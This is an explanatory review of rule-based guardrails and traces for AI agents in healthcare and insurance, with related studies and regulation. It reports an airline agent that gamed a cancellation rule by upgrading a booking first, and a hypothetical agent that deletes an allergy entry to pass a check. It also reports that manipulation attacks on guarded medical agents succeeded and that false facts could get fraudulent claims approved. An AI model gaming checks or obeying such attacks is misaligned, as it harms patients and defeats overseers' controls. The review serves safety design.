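Code could not enforce 33 of the 126 requirements in the Carnegie Mellon study, and 23 of those were medical. The researchers describe four recurring kinds of requirement that code could not enforce. Some concern style, such as a medical assistant staying neutral and offering no medical judgement. Others forbid the agent to invent information. Others require it to follow a procedure, such as getting a passenger's details before the details of the trip. The rest need common sense, such as a rule that an airline agent may offer compensation only if the customer explicitly asks for it.

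For most of these, the code has no reliable named fact to test. It can compare the name on a ticket with the customer's name, but deciding whether someone "explicitly asked" requires a judgement about language. Mondl and colleagues left out the medical rule against assuming missing details for the same reason, since the finished order does not show whether the user specified a detail or the model filled it in.

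A guardrail checks only what an agent does through tools, but many of the rules also concern what it writes. If an agent tells a doctor that amoxicillin is safe for an allergic patient, there is no tool call to block. Sankar and colleagues tried to manipulate medical agents that had a guardrail. Five kinds of attack, including attempts to make the agent ignore allergies or alter a diagnosis, still succeeded in 21% to 37% of cases.

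Developers can often make a vague rule enforceable by replacing it with a more precise one. The Carnegie Mellon researchers suggest blocking compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". This rule is easy to enforce, but it also blocks compensation for a customer who writes "I want my money back".

*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) makes the same kind of substitution in medicine. Its example is haemodynamic instability, a dangerous failure of the circulation, which software can test for as a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg for more than 15 minutes. Clinicians can debate and adjust that threshold, but the rule would count a patient as stable even if only strong drugs kept their pressure at 70 mmHg.

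In the Cedar rules, a substituted check can lose much of the original requirement's meaning. Before an agent orders a drug, the user must confirm that someone has reviewed the patient's allergies. The software looks for words such as "allergy", "checked" or "none" in the user's messages, but the rule never compares the drug with the allergy list. As described, the software could count a doctor's message that "she has a penicillin allergy" as confirmation. The agent could then order amoxicillin, and the order would be logged as having passed the allergy check.

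The dosing rule has a similar gap. It checks that the order includes a time, a route and an amount, but not whether they are right for the patient.

The 74% figure therefore measures how many requirements code can check in some form, not how much danger it removes. Automatic translation of rules adds further errors. A language model drafted 79 airline rules, of which Yu, Kim and Choi kept only ten. One draft required customers to prove their identity before any tool could be used, so it also blocked the tools for proving identity.

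### A solver that decides insurance claims

With a guardrail, the model makes the decision and the rules can only refuse it. Peer and Stabinger (2025), in *ATA*, describe Autonomous Trustworthy Agents, in which the rules make the decision. They tested the design on insurance claims:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro translates the contract, which runs to between 20 and 50 pages, into logical rules.
2. A person can compare the rules with the contract and correct them.
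3. For each claim, the smaller model Gemini 2.5 Flash extracts the facts, such as `is_sister(Alice, Bob)`.
4. A solver, which tests whether a set of logical statements can all be true, adds the statement that the claim is not covered. If this contradicts the rules and facts, the contract must cover the claim.

For an approved claim, the solver also returns the rules and facts that produced the contradiction. These form the trace.

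| System | Travel | Electronics | Dental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no reasoning | 51.0% | 60.7% | 76.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 65.9% | 73.1% | 91.5% |
| Solver, uncorrected rules | 72.9% | 74.0% | 88.6% |
| Solver, corrected rules | 87.2% | Not reported | Not reported |

Without corrections, the solver had a clear advantage only on travel claims. Correcting the rules added 14 points. Adding missing clauses, adding missing concepts and clarifying ambiguous definitions each accounted for about a third of that gain. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model working alone on travel claims, reached 76.5%.

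This is good evidence that people can find and fix errors in explicit rules. It is weaker evidence that the design beats a language model, because nobody spent similar effort improving the model's prompt. Peer and Stabinger also made the corrections themselves, though without looking at the test claims. All the models are now more than a year old.

The data are private, and the scores do not fit the stated sample sizes. The solver's accuracy on the 130 travel claims was 72.94% in every run, but that would mean 94.8 correct answers, which is not a whole number. The test may have used only some of the claims.

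Repeated runs gave identical results, but the decisions still depended on the facts that the language model extracted. When Peer and Stabinger kept a corrected set of rules and switched to a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, accuracy on travel claims fell from 87.2% to 76.2%. They describe the system as immune to prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in a claim. But they acknowledge that an attacker could change the facts that reach the solver, and a false fact may be enough to get a fraudulent claim approved.

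### Reasons for refused and allowed orders

A refused order has an exact reason, and a reviewer can rerun the check. Sankar and colleagues replayed 7,720 decisions from their logs and got the same verdict every time.

They also searched for small changes that would have made refused calls acceptable. Of 252 refusals caused by a wrong value, the search found a permissible alternative for 88, usually in a few thousandths of a second. For the levofloxacin order, a search like this could return "every 48 hours", so a reviewer could see what was wrong with the draft.

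The entry for an allowed order explains much less. It shows that levofloxacin every 48 hours broke none of the four rules, but not why the model chose it.

Peer and Stabinger's system has the opposite imbalance. An approved claim comes with a proof, but for a rejected claim the solver returns only a scenario in which the rules and facts hold and the claim is not covered, possibly because the model missed a fact. Both designs give an exact reason only for the outcome that the rules have to establish.

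A hospital could therefore record a positive reason for each approved order by requiring that a rule explicitly permit it. For example, a rule might allow levofloxacin only for listed infections, and only with a supporting test result. But someone would have to write such rules for every drug, and the diagnosis that a rule checks might still come from the model.

A rule may also allow an action because of a fact that the agent itself changed. In one of the *Soteria* runs, a customer wanted to cancel two flights. The agent upgraded one booking to business class so that it would qualify for cancellation, then cancelled both, and the benchmark gave the agent full marks. A log entry for the cancellation alone could correctly record that the booking was in business class without showing that the agent had upgraded it.

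In the same way, an agent with permission to edit allergy lists could delete the penicillin entry and then order amoxicillin without breaking rule A1. Wu and colleagues propose storing a digital fingerprint of the facts from before the agent proposed an action. An auditor could use it to detect later changes to the record, but not a deletion the agent had made earlier as a separate action. The hospital would need another rule to stop the agent from editing the facts its guardrails depend on.

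## Experiments with people who review automated decisions

A log may contain the exact rule behind a decision, but it improves safety only if someone reads it and notices what is wrong. Experiments on explanations measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse: whether people like an explanation, whether it helps them understand the system, and whether it helps them catch the system's mistakes. Safety depends mostly on the third, and people can like an explanation or understand the system better without catching more mistakes.

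### Rules and examples in a diabetes task

In *Evaluating XAI* (explainable AI), van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) ran two experiments, each with 45 people who did not have diabetes. Participants imagined having type 1 diabetes and received advice to take more or less insulin than usual. One group saw only the advice. A second group also saw a rule behind it. For example, the system advised a lower dose because the temperature was below 10 °C, and would have advised a normal dose above 30 °C. A third group saw the advice with two similar past situations, one where the same advice had proved correct and one where different advice had proved correct.

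The first experiment measured understanding. After 18 practice cases, participants predicted the system's advice in 30 new situations and named the factor that decided it. People who had seen rules were much better at naming the factor, and the type of explanation accounted for about 41% of the variation in these scores. They were not significantly better at predicting the advice. They also felt they understood the system better than people without explanations did, but across all participants this feeling was almost uncorrelated with the ability to predict the advice (*r* = −0.007).

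The second experiment tested overreliance, or following advice when it is wrong. The system now used some incorrect thresholds. For example, it counted a day as hot enough to affect the dose only above 31 °C, instead of the correct 26 °C. Its advice was right two-thirds of the time, and participants could learn from feedback during practice when it failed.

Both groups with explanations followed the advice more often than the group without them, but neither made significantly more correct decisions. Participants chose between two doses, so those who saw explanations probably accepted more wrong advice as well as more right advice.

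The evidence is stronger for examples (*p* < 0.001) than for rules (*p* = 0.049). The result for rules also depended on leaving out one participant who followed the advice only a third of the time.

Several participants said they wanted to know the reason behind a rule. Like MYCIN's explanations, these rules included a threshold but no medical argument for it, so a person who read "above 31 °C" could not work out that the threshold should be 26 °C.

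### A transparent model and its largest error

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 online workers estimated apartment prices with help from a model. Everyone saw the same predictions. Some people also saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while for others the formula was hidden. In most of the experiments, the researchers also varied whether the model used two features of the apartment or eight.

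People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. They did not follow its predictions for ordinary apartments any more closely than other participants did, although following them more closely would have helped most people.

The researchers then showed everyone an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model greatly overpriced it because its formula counted bathrooms without considering the number of bedrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who could not. The last column below gives the size of that disadvantage, calculated from the paper's test statistics.

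| Experiment | Participants | Condition | Disadvantage of seeing the formula (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | 0.19 |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | 0.34 |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimate before seeing the model | 0.01 (not significant) |
| 4 | 397 | No warning | 0.37 |
| 4 | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual layout | 0.00 (not significant) |

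These effects are small to moderate, and the last three rows suggest a cause. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers overloaded people, who then failed to notice how odd the apartment was. Making an estimate first, or reading a warning, directed their attention back to the apartment.

A pharmacist could make the same mistake by reading that an order passed four checks and not looking at the patient's chart, although the participants were non-experts working with a pricing formula, not a rule trace. The results also suggest an easy precaution, which is to have the pharmacist choose a dose before seeing the agent's order and its trace.

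### Clinicians and biased predictions

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran the largest of these experiments with health professionals, reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

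Each clinician saw two cases without AI and six with a model's predictions. In three of those six, the researchers used a model that they had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the model. Without AI, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate.

| Model | Change in accuracy, prediction only | Change in accuracy, prediction and heatmap |
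|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered only about two of the 11 points lost to the biased model. This difference was not statistically significant, and its 95% confidence interval ran from a harm of 2.7 points to a benefit of 7.2, so a modest benefit remains possible.

The bias was sometimes visible in the heatmap. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one model rated pneumonia as highly likely in patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it.

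This is stronger evidence against heatmaps than against rules. With a heatmap, a clinician has to infer from a highlighted collarbone that the model is responding to age. A rule trace could show "age 80 or over, therefore pneumonia likely", which many doctors would reject immediately. The experiment did not include such a trace, so it does not show how many would.

Other research on medical images gives little reason to expect large benefits from highlighting. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% when the system also highlighted the regions that influenced the prediction. The last increase was not significant.

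### Studies that measure something else

Many evaluations measure only whether people like an explanation. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* asked ten hospital specialists how understandable and useful they found several kinds of explanation. Two eye specialists similarly gave corneal reports 4.8 out of 5. Such ratings are useful mainly for choosing a layout.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* measured accuracy using only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so it did not test whether people catch mistakes. An explanation that persuaded people to accept any advice would have scored well. The authors acknowledge this limitation and recommend that later studies include incorrect advice.

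### Planted errors in written reasoning

A newer experiment measured both what people liked and what they caught. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people, recruited through university classes, reasoning that GPT-5 had generated for arithmetic, factual and logic problems. The reasoning came in six formats, and the researchers had planted one error in some of the examples. These are the results for four of the formats:

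| Format | Chosen as favourite | Planted error located | False alarms on correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| A plan, followed by its steps | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| A general template, then applied | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

The format people liked most, a plan followed by its steps, was among the worst for finding errors. People also disagreed widely about which step mattered most, even when the layout was meant to make this obvious.

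The false-alarm rates are uncertain because each person judged only one example in each format. The gap between 7.7% and 19.2% comes from about three extra mistakes. The gap in locating errors is much larger, but the errors in the first two formats came from only six problems, and some may have been easier to spot in one format than in the other.

Lim and colleagues conclude that people's preferences differ sharply from their performance. This is true of the plan format but less so of the series of smaller problems. Participants most often picked the series as the best format for locating errors, and they located 90.5% of the errors in it, though they also raised the most false alarms with it.

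GPT-5 wrote all of the text in these formats and no rule engine checked it, so none of them was a symbolic trace. The experiment shows that dividing reasoning into labelled parts does not reliably help a reader find a mistake. A rule trace also has labelled parts, but unlike GPT-5's plans, it records steps that a program carried out.

### How little research covers rule traces

There appear to be very few experiments in which clinicians, auditors or safety engineers look for errors in rule traces or proof chains. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026), a review of 273 studies that used symbolic methods to explain or constrain neural networks, found few studies with human participants. It recommends user studies or "auditor-centric protocols" for high-stakes systems. An earlier review of papers from 2021 and 2022, *Neuro-Symbolic methods for Trustworthy AI* (Michel--Delétie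 and Sarker), notes that researchers generally assess the interpretability of their own systems.

The claim that rule traces help reviewers therefore rests mainly on arguments about what a trace contains. The experiments with lay people and clinicians are relevant, but they tested simpler explanations under different conditions.

### Trained auditors working offline

Defenders of traceability can reply that these experiments tested the wrong people. An online worker paid a dollar or two to estimate apartment prices has little reason to study a formula. A clinician with a patient waiting is short of time and may already ignore alerts because there are so many. An auditor works after the event, knows the format, and can compare hundreds of cases and look up the original records. An auditor might therefore use a trace that would distract a hurried user.

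The pricing experiments partly support this reply. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed an apartment that the model would misprice by reading the formula and seeing how much bathrooms added to the price. They say this would have been harder with a black box. Seeing the formula helped experts find a weakness in advance, but it made lay people less likely to notice that weakness in a particular case.

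*ProReviewer* (2026) includes a small offline audit. The system reviews scientific papers and records the evidence for each of its comments in a log. Two people checked 120 comments on 30 papers, first against the log and then against the papers. The log supported 98.3% of the comments, but only 87.2% of the cited log entries were faithful to the paper. Some entries contained a number from the wrong row of a table. 84.2% of the comments passed both checks.

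An auditor who read only the log would have accepted nearly every comment. No second group audited the same comments without a log, so the study cannot show how much time the log saved or how many more errors it helped auditors find.

The reply also has a limited scope, because an offline audit can prevent future wrong orders but not one a patient has already received. If a hospital relies on a pharmacist to stop wrong orders as they come in, the experiments with hurried users are more relevant.

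### What a fair test would compare

A fair test would give hospital pharmacists or professional auditors the same antibiotic orders, from the same agent, with one of three records chosen at random:

1. the order and the patient's chart;
2. the order, the chart and a full log of the agent's prompts, tool results, written reasoning and sources;
3. everything in the second record, plus each rule check with its verdict, the version of the rule and the facts it used.

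The important comparison is between the full log with rule checks and the full log without them. If researchers compared the rule checks only with the bare order, they would credit the rules with benefits that ordinary logging also provides. All participants would need training in the format they are given, and researchers should test them with and without a time limit.

The choice of planted errors could decide the result. If every error broke a coded rule, the rule checks would look extremely useful, although a working guardrail would already have blocked those orders. Stan and colleagues list wrong links between symbols and the world among the common failures of hybrid systems, so the test should include some:

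| Planted error | What the rule checks would show |
|---|---|
| The kidney result belongs to another patient | A pass, with a link to the wrong report |
| The agent recorded a clearance of 35 as 53 | A pass, based on 53 |
| The dosing rule is out of date | A pass, with the old version number |
| The drug interacts with another, and no rule covers this | A pass on every rule, with no mention of the interaction |

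Most of the orders should be correct, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this problem using language models as reviewers. Five models judged restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the user's requirements. The models caught more than 99% of the bad recommendations with or without a trace. But as the traces became more detailed, one model went from rejecting 58% of the good recommendations to rejecting 96%. The two strongest models' rejection rates barely changed. No people took part, so human reviewers might respond differently.

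Chen and colleagues separate the ability to tell good work from bad (*d*′) from the general tendency to reject (*c*). If *H* is the share of wrong orders that a reviewer rejects and *F* the share of correct orders that the reviewer rejects, then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher *d*′ means better judgement, and a lower *c* means more suspicion. Suppose two pharmacists each review 500 orders a week, of which ten are wrong:

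| | Wrong orders rejected | Correct orders rejected | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist A | 90% (9 of 10) | 10% (49 of 490) | 2.56 | 0.00 |
| Pharmacist B | 97% (9.7 of 10, on average) | 25% (about 122 of 490) | 2.56 | −0.60 |

Pharmacist B catches slightly more errors than Pharmacist A but is no better at telling errors from correct orders, and delays correct orders for about 73 more patients each week. A study that reported only the errors caught would rank B higher. If rule checks moved pharmacists from A's results to B's, the checks would have made pharmacists more suspicious without improving their judgement.

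Researchers should also record how long each review takes and whether the reviewer identifies the cause of an error. Finding the outdated rule behind a high dose protects every patient the rule covers, rather than only the patient whose order is rejected because "the dose looks high". Some errors may be visible only across many cases, so auditors should also check a large batch of orders for a shared fault.

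To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 70% to 80% in the share of errors caught, such a study would need about 290 judgements of wrong orders for each type of record. If each pharmacist saw ten wrong orders, each group would need at least 29 pharmacists, and probably more because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other.

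## What hospitals use and what regulators ask to see

Hospitals already buy software without waiting for such an experiment, and regulators already decide which records its makers must keep. Advocates of hybrid agents cite both practices as support, arguing that hospitals prefer symbolic systems and that the law favours such systems.

### The survey behind "symbolic systems dominate"

The claim that symbolic systems dominate healthcare comes from the 2025 survey by Abou Ali and Dornaika. They started with 165 records on agentic AI, kept 78 after removing duplicates and irrelevant work, and added 12 classic papers, for a total of 90. Even a perfect count of these publications would show only what researchers write about, which may differ from what hospitals use.

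The search was also unlikely to find much hospital software. The search terms listed in the survey for symbolic AI are mostly names of research architectures and methods, such as "BDI agent", "SOAR" and "symbolic planning". They do not include "expert system" or "clinical decision support".

Only four of the 90 publications appear under healthcare, in a row labelled "Symbolic / Hybrid". They cover mental health care, breast ultrasound reports, a medical assistant that runs on local devices, and a telecare chatbot. All four titles mention a large language model or LangChain, a toolkit for chaining calls to language models. Elsewhere in the survey, Abou Ali and Dornaika classify LangChain as neural and give the ultrasound system as an example of its use. They also describe the local medical assistant as neural.

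These systems seem to count as symbolic because their developers constrained them. Abou Ali and Dornaika note that neural tools in healthcare often run inside deterministic pipelines. But a pipeline can be deterministic without containing any rules about patients. None of the ten categories in Abou Ali and Dornaika's table is labelled purely symbolic.

The main example cited of a deployed system is an electronic health record with AI features, sold by MEDITECH. The source for the claim that it has "deterministic, auditable pipelines" is a MEDITECH publication.

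The survey is also inconsistent about traceability. It describes coordination between neural agents as opaque and hard to trace, and lists CrewAI, a toolkit for teams of language-model agents, among the examples. But in its discussion of finance, it credits CrewAI with "a clear, auditable trail of agent actions".

Abou Ali and Dornaika acknowledge that classifying a hybrid system as either symbolic or neural can oversimplify it. Their evidence supports the claim that developers of medical agents often place a language model inside a fixed workflow, but not the broader claim that symbolic systems dominate healthcare.

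### Rules, predictions and language models in hospitals

There is better evidence that rules are common in hospitals. US certification standards for electronic health records have long required software that checks new drug orders against a patient's allergies and other drugs. By 2021, 96% of the country's general hospitals had a certified system, according to the federal office for health information technology. Simple rules therefore arguably dominate, in the sense of being installed almost everywhere.

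Most of these rules interrupt a person who is placing an order and are not part of an agent. They also run alongside neural and statistical software. The same office reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI connected to their records in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. These models estimate, for example, a patient's risk of deteriorating or returning to hospital.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised. The list has well over a thousand entries, about three-quarters of them in radiology, where neural networks are the usual way to analyse images. It includes each device's maker, date and medical specialty but not its method, so it does not show what share of devices are symbolic, neural or hybrid. It also leaves out most allergy alerts, which the FDA does not class as AI-enabled devices.

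Hospitals use language models for several tasks, including drafting notes and searching records. At Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, researchers built a language-model tool that retrieves passages from patients' records and checks them against a clinical trial's entry criteria. HealthDay's *AI-Assisted Screening Tool Speeds Trial Eligibility Determination* (2025) reports that the tool improved the rates of both eligibility decisions and enrolment compared with manual screening. Cleveland Clinic's *AI Screening Platform Accelerates Trial Recruitment in Polycythemia Vera* describes another language-model tool, tested on a phase III trial for a rare blood disease.

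These examples show that some hospitals also use language models for work with clinical consequences, but they don't establish how many hospitals use language models. A hospital may run an allergy rule, a risk model and a language model on the same patient's record, so the share of "symbolic" systems depends on whether one counts installations, decisions or new purchases.

### A hybrid that looks for trial patients

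One neuro-symbolic tool has reached routine research work, helping staff search patients' records for people who might qualify for a cancer trial, a step required before anyone can enrol. In October 2026, So Hee Ahn of the University of Pennsylvania presented results from its use for a national phase III prostate cancer trial. *Neurosymbolic AI Model Improves Efficiency and Inclusivity of Prescreening Process* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that the tool made the work more efficient and increased the diversity of the patients considered eligible. The summary gives no figures for either.

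BiotechHunter's *Leveraging EA8191 to Assess AI-Augmented EHR Abstraction*, a registry entry for what appears to be the same study, describes how the tool works:

1. Researchers select patients who have an appointment with a relevant doctor in the next two months, and remove identifying details from their charts.
2. Software from the company Mendel extracts the facts that the trial's entry criteria depend on.
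3. The software ranks the patients by how many criteria they meet.

The ranking is easy to trace because a reader can count the criteria each patient meets. But a trial normally requires a patient to meet every criterion, and someone who fails just one could still rank near the top. Staff can catch that by reading the chart. They are less likely to notice when an eligible patient ranks low because part of the record is at another hospital and the software found few facts.

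The study planned to include 300 patients. According to its Veeva entry, it compares people working with AI against a historical control, meaning earlier screening for the same trial. Any change in staff, patients or record-keeping since then could be mistaken for an effect of the tool.

A related randomised study gives firmer evidence. It compared research staff alone, AI alone, and staff with AI. Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials* reports that staff with AI were the most accurate and that AI alone was less accurate than people. The AI helped most with complicated criteria such as tumour markers and cancer stage.

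AI improved staff accuracy modestly. In an interim analysis of 74 patients, Clinical Trials Arena reported accuracies of 78.7% for staff with AI, 76.7% for staff alone and 63.5% for AI alone. *Joint Human and AI Teams Bring Real-Time Trial Matching*, from the company Massive Bio, gives later figures of 76.1% with AI and 71.5% without. The interim analysis also suggested that AI saved time, but the time saving was not significant in the final results.

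Mendel funded the randomised study but had no role in its design or analysis. According to ASCO, Ravi Parikh, who co-led the study and interviewed Ahn for the 2026 summary, has disclosed owning Mendel stock, consulting for the company and receiving research funding from it. These ties make an independent test more valuable, though they don't invalidate the results.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the symbolic part. The gain could come from the language processing alone, since the tool at Mass General Brigham improved enrolment with a language model and retrieval. The studies also did not measure whether a trace helped staff notice a wrongly extracted fact. That would be the most useful thing for a trace to do, given that AI alone reached 63.5% in the interim analysis.

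Other neuro-symbolic matching tools face the same problem with missing records. CancerNetwork's *Closing the Trial Access Gap* describes a test in which the largest difference in F1 between demographic groups was about seven points, between white and Black patients. The article attributes this mainly to fragmented histories and missing data rather than bias in the model. The cause matters little to an eligible patient whom the software overlooks. A rule that treats an unrecorded fact as an unmet criterion can exclude eligible patients because their records are incomplete.

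*TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity* describes a better way to handle missing information. In this workflow, a rule engine classifies each patient as eligible, ineligible or ambiguous. If a case is ambiguous, the software emails the investigator to ask for the missing facts, a language model reads the reply, and the rule engine classifies the patient again. The developers have so far tested the workflow only on synthetic cases.

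Trial matching also shows that a single accuracy figure can mislead. Massive Bio reports a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.84 for its own hybrid matcher, tested on 3,804 patients, meaning that it finds 84% of suitable patients and correctly rejects 84% of unsuitable ones. If 50 of every 1,000 patients were suitable, the matcher would flag 42 of them along with 152 unsuitable patients. Only about 22% of flagged patients would qualify, so staff would still have to check each one.

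### HAIMEDA and its damage reports

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes HAIMEDA, a hybrid system for writing reports on damaged medical devices. Sigloch and Benzmüller developed it with a court-recognised expert in Germany who assesses such damage for insurers, courts and public authorities. Confidentiality duties prevent the expert from sending case material to an outside company, so everything runs on a local computer. The language model is a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, trained further on 899 earlier reports.

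Rules act before the model writes anything. To draft a description of the damage, for instance, the system needs one of two sets of facts:

(device type ∧ serial number ∧ category) ∨ (category ∧ damage description ∧ party involved).

If the serial number is missing, the second set may still be enough. If neither set is complete, the system does not generate the text and instead lists what is missing.

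After the model has written a chapter, the system compares it with the source material. It uses pattern rules to extract dates, numbers and identifiers, whose values must match the source exactly. It accepts "03.11.2024" for "2024-11-03", which is the same date in another format, but rejects the identifier "BF-1HTJO" if the source has "BF-1HTJ0", with a zero at the end. Whole sentences have no exact form to match, so the system uses a combined score, based largely on a neural measure of similarity in meaning, to determine whether the source supports them. The expert then reviews each discrepancy.

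Sigloch and Benzmüller tested each check 100 times, using real statements, planted falsehoods and texts from which they had removed important facts:

| What the check covers | Main method | Invented content caught | Missing content caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required facts, before writing | Logical rules | Not applicable | 100% |
| Dates, numbers, identifiers | Pattern rules | 83% | 90% |
| Phrases | Rules about meaning | 76% | 90% |
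| Whole statements | Similarity scores | 72% | 65% |

Rules work best in the first row, because a required field is either there or not. It is more surprising that the system caught only 83% of invented values, since comparing two identifiers is exact. A pattern rule can compare only values that match its patterns, and Sigloch and Benzmüller confirm that the results depend on how many formats those patterns cover.

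The gap between 83% and 72% may also be partly due to chance. If each run tested one planted error, a difference this large would fall just short of statistical significance. The tests included correct statements, but the results do not include a false-alarm rate, and the detection rates are hard to judge without one.

The reported 30% time saving covers all of the expert's desk work, not only writing. It comes from comparing three reports written with HAIMEDA and three written without it, all by the same expert. Writing time fell by half and document research by a third, but final review took twice as long. These figures give a 30% saving only if review took at most about 13% of the expert's desk time without HAIMEDA. With HAIMEDA, review could take as much as 38% of the reduced total.

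More review may be appropriate, since someone should check what a model has written. But Sigloch and Benzmüller did not test for automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough scrutiny. The expert gave the system 62.5 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, on which the average product scores about 68.

HAIMEDA's log is a compromise between privacy and traceability. It records decisions without the sensitive content they were based on, which protects patients if the log leaks. An auditor could see from the log that the system accepted a serial number, but would also need the case file to check the number and complete the audit.

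### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes its most detailed duties on high-risk systems. Software that recommends treatment is normally a medical device that an independent body must assess before sale, which makes it high-risk under the Act. An agent that chooses antibiotics would therefore usually be subject to these duties.

The dates in the Act's 2024 text are a poor basis for planning. Rombach and colleagues write that the high-risk duties take effect on 2 August 2026. The 2024 text set that date for uses listed in the Act's third annex, such as triage of emergency patients, but gave medical devices and other regulated products until 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A month later it proposed relying mainly on medical-device law for AI in medical devices,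 instead of applying the Act's high-risk duties directly.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The article lists the fields a log must contain only for remote biometric identification. Other articles require the system's provider and the hospital each to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. A careful log of a neural agent's prompts, tool calls and results could meet these requirements without any rule checks.

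Article 13, on transparency, requires that the hospital be able to interpret the system's output and use it properly. The instructions must state the system's accuracy, its limits and, where applicable, its ability to explain its output. The words "where applicable" allow for systems that offer no explanation of individual outputs. The technical documentation must also describe the system's general logic and give the reasons for the main design choices, but this does not require each decision to be derived from a stated rule.

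Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee the system, recognise the risk of automation bias, and disregard, override or stop the system. The article permits oversight measures that are built into the system, measures that the hospital carries out itself, or both, so a requirement that a pharmacist approve every order could count. Rombach and colleagues interpret the article more narrowly, as a demand for controls that engineers build into the system.

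Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision, if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right covers only systems in Annex III, so a patient could invoke it over emergency triage, but not over an ordinary antibiotic recommendation from software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

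The Act may not apply to the simplest symbolic systems, because its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. A hospital's stand-alone allergy alert could therefore fall outside the Act, while the same rule inside an agent with a language model would be part of a regulated system.

### What the FDA and software standards require

US law gives makers of decision-support software an incentive to show how it reaches its recommendations. Since 2016, such software has been exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support or provide recommendations to a health professional. The professional must also be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

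The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. The guidance recommends a plain-language account of how the software reaches its recommendations, what data its makers used and how well it performed in testing. The software should also point out missing patient data. The revision is more lenient towards software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

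A rule trace is a natural way to meet the last condition. If the software recommends levofloxacin every 48 hours, a doctor can check the clearance of 35 and the dosing rule. But a symbolic system does not necessarily meet the condition. The diagnostic system SymptomWise gives a doctor little to review because its deterministic module uses an undisclosed formula. A language model that links a recommendation to the laboratory result and the guideline might provide more. The experiments with clinicians also suggest that people who can review a recommendation will not necessarily notice when it is wrong.

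The exemption is for recommendations. An agent that places an antibiotic order by itself does more than support a clinician's decision, so its maker could not rely on the exemption, however clear the agent's rules were.

Software standards use the word "traceability" in another sense. IEC 62304, the main international standard for developing medical-device software, sorts software into three classes according to the harm a failure could cause. For the two higher classes, developers have to trace each dangerous situation to its possible cause in the software, then to the measure that controls it and the test of that measure. For the antibiotic agent, one such chain might be:

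- Danger: a patient with poor kidney function receives too much levofloxacin.
- Cause: the language model ignores the clearance.
- Control: the rule engine refuses doses less than 48 hours apart if the clearance is below 50.
- Test: engineers submit orders with clearances just above and just below 50.

These links describe the product before anyone uses it, so they can be complete even if the hospital has no record of what the agent ordered on a given day. An investigator may need both the links and a log of the orders, because the log would not show that the developers had considered the danger.

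A developer could use a second neural network as the control instead of a rule, and report how many errors it catches when reviewing doses. But a coded threshold is much easier to test.

| Source of the requirement | What it requires | Where explicit rules can help |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Automatic records of events | They add the reason for each refusal |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Output that people can interpret and override | They show which facts to check |
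| AI Act, Article 86 | The main elements of certain decisions, on request | They identify the rule that decided the outcome |
| FDA guidance on decision support | A basis that clinicians can review, for exempt software | They state the basis of a recommendation |
| IEC 62304 | Links from dangers to controls and tests | They make controls easier to test |

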